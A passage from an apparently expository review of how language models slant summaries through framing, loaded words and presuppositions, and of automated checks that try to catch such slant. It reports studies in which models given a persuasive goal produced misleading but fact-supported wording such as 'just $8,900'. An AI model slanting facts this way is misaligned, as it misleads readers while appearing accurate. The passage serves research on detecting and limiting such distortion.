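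The estimated size of the framing effect depends on which model judges it. Qwen3-8B, the original judge, gave the same score as a human in 79 of 100 sampled cases. Replacing it with Llama 3.1 70B raised the estimated shift from 0.185 to 0.294 for one model and from 0.234 to 0.315 for another. The researchers also showed two annotators the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest overall distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without revealing which summary was written with the goal. The annotators judged the goal version more misleading 56% of the time in the high-scoring pairs and 14% of the time in the low-scoring ones. The scores therefore track what readers notice, although the annotators often saw nothing misleading even in the highest-scoring pairs.

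### What an instructed goal can show

The experiment is good evidence about assistants that work for an organisation with something to sell. Their developers may well write instructions like these, which can produce wording such as "just $8,900" without asking for deception. Shifts were largest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

This result is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, in which a person asks a question and no one has given the model a goal. $D$ is a difference from the model's own neutral summary, so any slant that both summaries share cancels out. The neutral summaries also contained judgements. In the health-plan scenario, the neutral summary calls $8,900 a "high" limit and concludes that costs would be unpredictable, but the six facts set no standard for "high" or "just". Part of the measured shift may therefore come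 from dropping a warning that the model had added to the neutral summary on its own.

The neutral instruction also told the model to use only the provided facts, while the goal instruction did not. Giannouris and colleagues removed that sentence for two small models and found almost the same framing shifts. They also told the same models, in the goal instruction, not to soften or amplify any fact. This cut the framing shift by almost two thirds, to 0.065 and 0.087.

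### Framing in news summaries

News summaries give a model no explicit goal, so they are closer to ordinary use. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 short summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Summaries counted as framed if they presented the story through a particular interpretation, for example by using loaded words, assigning blame or stressing one aspect. One journalist's summary says a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A system's summary of the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

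Three older GPT models voted on each summary. An expert in framing labelled 320 of the summaries by hand, consulting a second expert when unsure. The expert found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had labelled framed, and in 16.3% of those they had labelled not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the totals. If the models label a share $q$ of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

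$$0.778\,q + 0.163\,(1-q).$$

The correction makes averages more realistic, but it assumes the models make the same kinds of mistakes for every system and topic. It also keeps every estimate between 16.3% and 77.8%, even for a system that never frames anything.

By this measure, journalists framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Nearly all the more capable systems, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, exceeded the journalists' rate for political stories, and many exceeded their rate for health and science. Systems trained on the BBC's own summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without that training. This resembles the effect of WebNLG on Qwen and again suggests that training can change how often models frame stories.

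These rates measure framing relative to a journalist's summary, not errors. A system's summary could count as framed because it kept an interpretation from the article that the journalist left out. Longer summaries were also slightly more likely to count as framed.

Removing loaded words can also distort a source, so a neutral tone is a poor test of whether a summary is faithful. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) discusses an article that quotes campaigners' fierce condemnation of a US climate plan. A summary that says only that they "criticized" the plan is accurate but loses the strength of their objection, which the journalist chose to report. When Llama 3 summarised 60 articles with an ordinary prompt, readers rated the summaries 3.15 out of 5 for preserving the passages they had identified as morally charged. The score rose only to 3.33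 when the model also received a list of the charged words.

### Presuppositions in generated speeches

Presuppositions are harder to count because they are part of ordinary phrases. In *ChatGPT for President!*, Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025) counted them by hand in 16 texts. Eight were excerpts from speeches by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein. ChatGPT-4 wrote the other eight in February 2024, after receiving a politician's name, the occasion, a topic and the opening lines of a real speech.

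Two of the researchers marked presuppositions that convey a contestable opinion and kept only those they agreed on. For example, the phrase "the continuation of an immigration policy that is out of control", from ChatGPT's imitation of Le Pen, presupposes that the policy is out of control. They found 278 such cases, at a higher rate in ChatGPT's texts than in the politicians' own.

The clearest difference was in verbs that imply a change or an existing state, such as "defend", "build" and "reinforce". For six common verbs of this kind, they counted:

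| Politician | Cases in the real speeches | Cases in ChatGPT's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Le Pen | 2 | 11 |
| Macron | 10 | 13 |
| Meloni | 4 | 10 |
| Schlein | 2 | 17 |

ChatGPT's texts were about a third shorter than the politicians', so its overall rate was roughly four times as high. That ratio covers only six verbs, which Garassino and colleagues picked because they were common in the texts. Picking verbs this way would favour ChatGPT's vocabulary if its phrases were simply more repetitive. The politicians more often used noun phrases such as "your inhuman decree", which presuppose something just as contestable.

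The study shows that a model can produce such presuppositions fluently, but it gives little idea how often they would appear in a report on waiting times. It covers only sixteen texts from one old model, and asking a model to imitate a politician at a rally strongly encourages loaded language. The model also had no set of facts to report, so its texts could not be checked for departures from one.

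### Systems in which software fixes the facts

None of these studies tested a system that takes its facts from outside the model through a mechanism such as a renderer or a quotation check. The models that wrote speeches received no facts, and the others received data or an article but generated every word themselves. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' reports on clinical trials, where using software to fill slots did not reduce errors about the direction of an effect.

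How far the other rates carry over depends on the kind of error. In the basketball stories, a perfect renderer could have removed at most the 289 wrong numbers and names, and only if the model had chosen the right field each time.

A renderer would probably change very little in the goal-driven summaries, which already included nearly every fact. It would have printed the same $8,900 after the same "just". Only about 22% of the facts in the scenarios contain a number. The rest are statements, such as the rule about care outside the network, which a system would have to quote. The model could still label an exact quotation of that rule "emergency safety net", and a check that compares the quotation with its source would pass.

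## Checking and restricting the free text

Developers have to check the model's own wording to catch the "just" in "just $8,900." They can restrict which words the model may use, or let it write freely and test the result.

### Rules that license words

The simplest restriction sets a condition for each word used to make a claim about the data. Software searches the model's draft for the listed words and rejects the draft if a condition fails. The clinic's managers might set the rules below, though the thresholds here are invented. The change from 41 days to 38 is −7.3%.

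| Word | Condition | Clinic's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fell | `wait_2025 − wait_2024` is negative | −3 | Allowed |
| slightly | The change is under 10% | 7.3% | Allowed |
| sharply | The change is at least 20% | 7.3% | Blocked |
| still above the target | Both averages exceed the target | 41 and 38 against 30 | Allowed |
| again | The average also fell the year before | No figure for 2023 | Blocked |
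| only | A forecast or required fall was larger | No such field | Blocked |

A rule makes the standard visible, but somebody still has to choose that standard. For example, if the managers measured the fall as a share of the 2024 gap to the target, it would be 27%, and "sharply" would pass.

Developers can take thresholds from the way people write. In *When to Plummet and When to Soar*, Smiley, Plachouras and colleagues (2016) searched 14 million Reuters articles for phrases such as "rocketed up 19 percent". For each of 49 verbs, they found the range covering the middle half of the percentages used with it. Their program, written for a Thomson Reuters financial product, uses a verb only if the change lies in that verb's range. For a rise of 2%, it can choose among "move up", "rise", "gain", "advance" and "climb". The researchers left out "rebound" because it also implies a return from an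 earlier low.

They then showed people pairs of sentences, one with a verb inside its range and one with a verb outside its range. People found the first more natural in 709 of 1,000 pairs about rises and 663 of 1,000 about falls, where guessing would give 500. This tests naturalness, not accuracy. By definition, half of the journalists' own uses of each verb lie outside its range, so the range shows typical usage, and a verb used outside it can still be accurate.

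Adverbs are harder to define precisely. In *SlopeSeeker*, Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024) asked people to match words to arrows of different steepness. Adding "sharply" to a verb multiplied the angle they chose by about 1.5, and adding "slowly" multiplied it by about 0.4. But how steep a line looks also depends on the chart's proportions. A line that rises at 45 degrees in a square chart rises at only 18.4 degrees if the chart is made three times as wide, and the fitting word changes from "ascending" to something like "growing".

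Experts also disagree about such words. Reiter (2018) mentions one weather forecaster who would describe the wind as "easing" when its speed was low, and another who would do so when it was high. A fixed rule at least gives each word one meaning. *Making effective use of healthcare data using data-to-text technology* (2018) describes a study in which engineers preferred computer-written forecasts to ones written by meteorologists, partly because the computer used vague time expressions more consistently.

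Numerical rules can't distinguish words that differ only in attitude. *Can Nuanced Language Lead to More Actionable Insights?* (2024) gives the example of "stagnant" and "stable", which can describe the same flat line. A rule that ignores grammar will also pass "The target fell by 3 days" when only the average fell.

The software must also either allow or block words that have no rule. If it allows them, the model can write "nosedived" unchecked when the list has only "plunged". If it blocks them, the list has to include every word the model may need, and the system becomes a template system with more combinations. A short list of neutral verbs would be safest, but Zhang and colleagues point out that repeating "increase" and "decrease" sounds less natural.

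### Entailment in both directions

A test of entailment needs no list of words. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used RoBERTa, a small language model trained to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither:

1. Software turns each fact in the data into a simple sentence with a template.
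2. RoBERTa tests whether the generated text entails each fact. A failure signals an omission.
3. RoBERTa tests whether all the facts together entail the generated text. A failure signals an addition or a contradiction.

In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub by the riverside, and the generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." RoBERTa gives a 97% probability that the text entails the location, but only 4% that it entails "Blue Spice is a pub". It gives an 11% probability that the data entail the text, because the data don't include anything about children. The software therefore reports an omission and an addition.

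The sentence "Despite new funding, waits fell only slightly, to 38 days" should fail the third step for the same reason. But the software returns one result for the whole text, so the writer doesn't learn whether the problem is "new funding" or "only".

Dušek and Kasner compared the verdicts with expert annotations of restaurant descriptions. The method correctly judged 97.8% of the texts from one neural system but only 70.0% of those written by people, whose wording varied more. A handwritten pattern-matching program scored 99.5% on the system's texts and 88.5% on the human ones. Newer entailment models may handle varied wording better, but current language models also write with more variety than the system in this test.

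Some of the mistakes came from interpreting values. RoBERTa rejected "cheap" for a price under £20 and accepted "high restaurant" for a restaurant with high prices. The clinic could reduce such errors by adding its word rules to the facts. If the facts include "A change of under 10% is slight", "fell slightly" follows from the record.

The test for omissions works only if the text is supposed to report every fact in the data. A basketball report that selects from over 600 fields would always fail it. For such texts, Dušek and Kasner suggest testing only for additions, or checking for omissions only among the facts selected for the text. A developer could also make a few facts compulsory, such as the note that the clinic's average leaves out patients who gave up waiting. The test would then catch a misleading omission that a check for additions would miss.

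### Detectors that mark the faulty words

Span detectors show the writer which words are at fault. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, trained a detector with 4 billion parameters by having a larger model ask it guiding questions about its mistakes without revealing the answers. They tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of language model outputs in which people have marked the spans that the source contradicts or does not support. Precision and recall here count characters:

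| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |
| LettuceDetect-Large, an earlier trained detector | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| o3, prompted | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |

The best detector missed 40% of the unsupported text, and a third of the text it marked was in fact supported. It did much better at deciding whether an answer contained any unsupported text, with an F1 of 84.8%. It was trained on about 15,000 annotated answers from the same collection, while o3 and GPT-5 were given only instructions. Newer models have since replaced o3 and GPT-5.

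A system that rewrites every answer its detector flags will also alter answers that have no unsupported text. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a detector flagged 916 of 2,700 RAGTruth answers. Annotators had found unsupported text in 740 of the flagged answers, but none in the other 176 (19%).

A detector can look inside the model that wrote the text instead of comparing the text with the source. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) marks words that the retrieved documents influenced only weakly, whether directly or through earlier words. This might catch "new funding", which nothing in the clinic's record would prompt. It is less suited to misreadings, because a model that reports a fall as a rise may have drawn heavily on the right sentence.

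A detector's score also depends on the quality of the human annotations. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six language models mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, and compared the results with those of paid annotators who had passed a qualifying test. Agreement was only moderate, but the strongest models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with people and $3.60 with o3-mini.

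The researchers then judged samples of the marks without knowing which model had made them. They considered 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the human marks fully correct. Even the models' correct marks overlapped with human marks on just 51% of their characters, or 24% if the type of error also had to match. The samples gave rare types of error as much weight as common ones, and the models' sample included a second, harder task, so neither 49.5% nor 45.3% is a typical rate of correct marks. Still, when a detector disagrees with an annotator, the annotator may well be wrong.

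The models sometimes flagged rounded numbers as misleading and marked subjective phrases such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors. A system that acted on these flags would remove harmless stylistic choices. Span marking also doesn't suit omissions, because missing text has no span to mark.

The harder task, finding 18 propaganda techniques in news articles, is closer to detecting slant. The best model scored 0.16 for agreement with the expert annotations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts had scored 0.31 with one another before they resolved their disagreements.

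### Splitting a text into single claims

A long sentence can hide one false part among several true ones. Many checkers therefore have a language model split the text into short claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and test each one. The instructions in *CLATTER* (2025) count a text as supported only if the source $d$ supports every part:

$$d \text{ entails } c_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

*CREDENCE* (2026) shows the benefit of splitting claims with a scientific claim that lists three effects of the gene variant APOE4 on nerve cells. The first two are right, but the third is wrong because the claim has "causing" where the evidence supports "delaying". The claim passed when the software checked it whole, but the third part failed when the software checked it separately.

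The clinic's sentence about funding might split like this:

| Claim | Does the record back it? |
|---|---|
| The clinic received new funding | No |
| The average wait fell | Yes |
| The average wait in 2025 was 38 days | Yes |
| The fall was slight | Only if a rule defines "slight" |

Splitting turns the presupposition about funding into a claim that software can check. But it also removes "despite" and "only", which suggested that the money should have achieved more.

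Instructions for splitting can cause such losses. *TriQua* (2026) asks for facts that an outside checker could verify, and has a rule for sentences that mix fact and opinion, such as "The innovative Company X released Product Y". If the splitter keeps only the release, nobody checks "innovative". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tries to preserve connections by having the model list causes, contrasts and time order before it splits the sentence. *TRUST Agents* (2026) has the model return a logical formula for the parts and a list of causal links.

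A claim can also be too vague to check even when it stands alone. Kekatos and colleagues note that replacing "it" with a name does not specify which period, population or measure the claim is about. For example, "The clinic's waits fell" does not specify whether patients who gave up waiting are counted.

### True parts that form a false whole

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from true events told in the wrong order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence.

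They started with accurate summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story by adding one event at a time in the shuffled order. The amount of shuffling is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of pairs of events in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of events. The easiest lies have a $D$ of 0.80 to 0.90 and the hardest 0.05 to 0.15. There are 1,303 source texts, each with lies at four levels of difficulty.

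Zheng and colleagues measured how often an evaluator scores a true summary above a false one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time:

| Evaluator | Average over four levels |
|---|---|
| FActScore, which checks single facts | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, which checks facts and their order | 65.3% |

FActScore also used GPT-4o mini, so splitting the text removed almost all of the model's ability to spot these lies. This is expected, since each fact was true.

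DoveScore is the researchers' own remedy. It separates events from descriptions and computes

$$\alpha\, S_E\,(1 - D) + (1-\alpha)\,S_D,$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events, and $D$ compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source. Suppose a text states that the clinic hired a second doctor, that the average wait then fell, and that the target is 30 days. If the doctor actually arrived after the fall, all three facts are correct but the only pair of events is in the wrong order. FActScore would give the text 1, while DoveScore would give it $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 \times 0 + \frac{1}{3} \times 1 = \frac{1}{3}$.

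In practice, DoveScore beat GPT-4o mini's judgement of the whole text by only one point, because it relies on a model to work out the order of events, and the model often gets it wrong. The lies are also machine-generated, and the evaluators are old models. A newer model might do much better at judging whole texts, but a method that discards the order of events would still miss these lies.

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on claims whose most prominent part is right. In the clinic example, such a claim would be "The average wait fell to 38 days, closing most of the gap to the target." The first part matches the record, but the second is false because the gap shrank only from 11 days to 8. Spotting the error requires the old wait, the new wait and the target.

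They wrote about 200 such claims for each of three kinds of evidence. The table gives the share of false claims that four of the eight commercial models rejected, first for ordinary false claims and then for the new ones:

| Model | Clinical trial reports | Scientific tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
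| o4-mini | 91.1% → 76.8% | 88.0% → 77.0% | 87.8% → 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

All eight models did worse on the new claims for every kind of evidence. The smaller drops partly reflect caution, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected almost half of the true claims about charts.

Telling Gemini to list the parts of a claim and require support for each made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones, so it did not get better at telling them apart. Supplying the relevant facts one by one did not consistently help either. Supplying statements that combined those facts did help, which suggests that the models had the facts but failed to put them together. For numerical claims, ordinary software could do some of the combining, for example by adding "The gap to the target shrank by 27%" to the clinic's record before the check.

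### Checking what readers would infer

None of these tests covers a suggestion that the text never states. To catch such suggestions, Chan and colleagues propose *claim expansion*:

1. A language model lists inferences that readers would probably draw from a sentence, including ones that do not follow logically.
2. A logical checker tests each inference against the verified facts.
3. The sentence's score is the share of inferences that pass.

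Suppose the text is "The clinic hired a second doctor and the average wait fell to 38 days", and the doctor arrived in December 2025. The model might list four inferences: the clinic hired a second doctor, the average wait was 38 days, the doctor arrived before the wait fell, and the doctor caused the fall. The record supports only the first two, so the score is 0.5.

The score depends heavily on which inferences the model lists. If it adds six trivial ones, such as that the clinic has patients, and all of them pass, the score rises to 0.8 although the sentence is just as misleading. If it invents an inference that no reader would draw, such as that the first doctor had left, a sentence that isn't misleading loses points. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may produce invented or irrelevant inferences, and that social biases may affect which inferences they attribute to readers.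 They suggest having the model state its confidence in each inference and dropping or down-weighting the doubtful ones, which helps only if the model reports lower confidence when it is guessing.

Chan and colleagues' objection to a stricter logical test also applies to this method. If a text repeats word for word the verified fact that the central bank may raise interest rates, readers will reasonably infer that it also may not raise them. That inference fails the logical check, so claim expansion would lower the score of an exact quotation. Avoiding this would require a second judgement, presumably by another language model, about which illogical inferences are acceptable.

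Chan and colleagues accept this dependence on models, arguing that the task needs their humanlike habits of inference. They cite research in which trained models inferred that "warm" coffee is probably not hot. But their paper reports no experiment, so nobody knows how well the list would match what readers infer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed widely over misleading spans in weather texts, which is a poor sign for any method that relies on one model's output.

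### What gets through and what the writer loses

The procedures suggest how each check would handle the devices that mislead readers:

| Device | Word rules | Two-way entailment | Span detector | Claim splitting | Claim expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated verb: waits "plunged" | Yes | If the facts define the word | Sometimes | If the facts define the word | Sometimes |
| Presupposition: "despite new funding" | Only if "despite" has a rule | Usually | Usually | If the splitter writes it out | If the model lists it |
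| Implied cause: a doctor came "and" waits fell | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | If the model lists it |
| Omitted qualification | No | If the fact is compulsory | No | No | If the model lists the false impression |
| Supported but slanted choice of facts | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
| What the writer loses | Words without a rule | Loose paraphrases, and some choice of facts | Good text after false alarms | Sentences with one doubtful part | Sentences with harmless suggestions |

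Slant mostly gets through because the record backs every word.

The result also depends on what the system does after it rejects a draft. Suppose 20% of drafts mislead, and the check catches 60% of those but also rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 drafts, 72 good ones and 8 misleading ones pass. If the system asks for new drafts until one passes, 10% of the published texts will mislead. If it replaces each rejected draft with a sound template, only 8% will mislead, but one text in five will read like a template.
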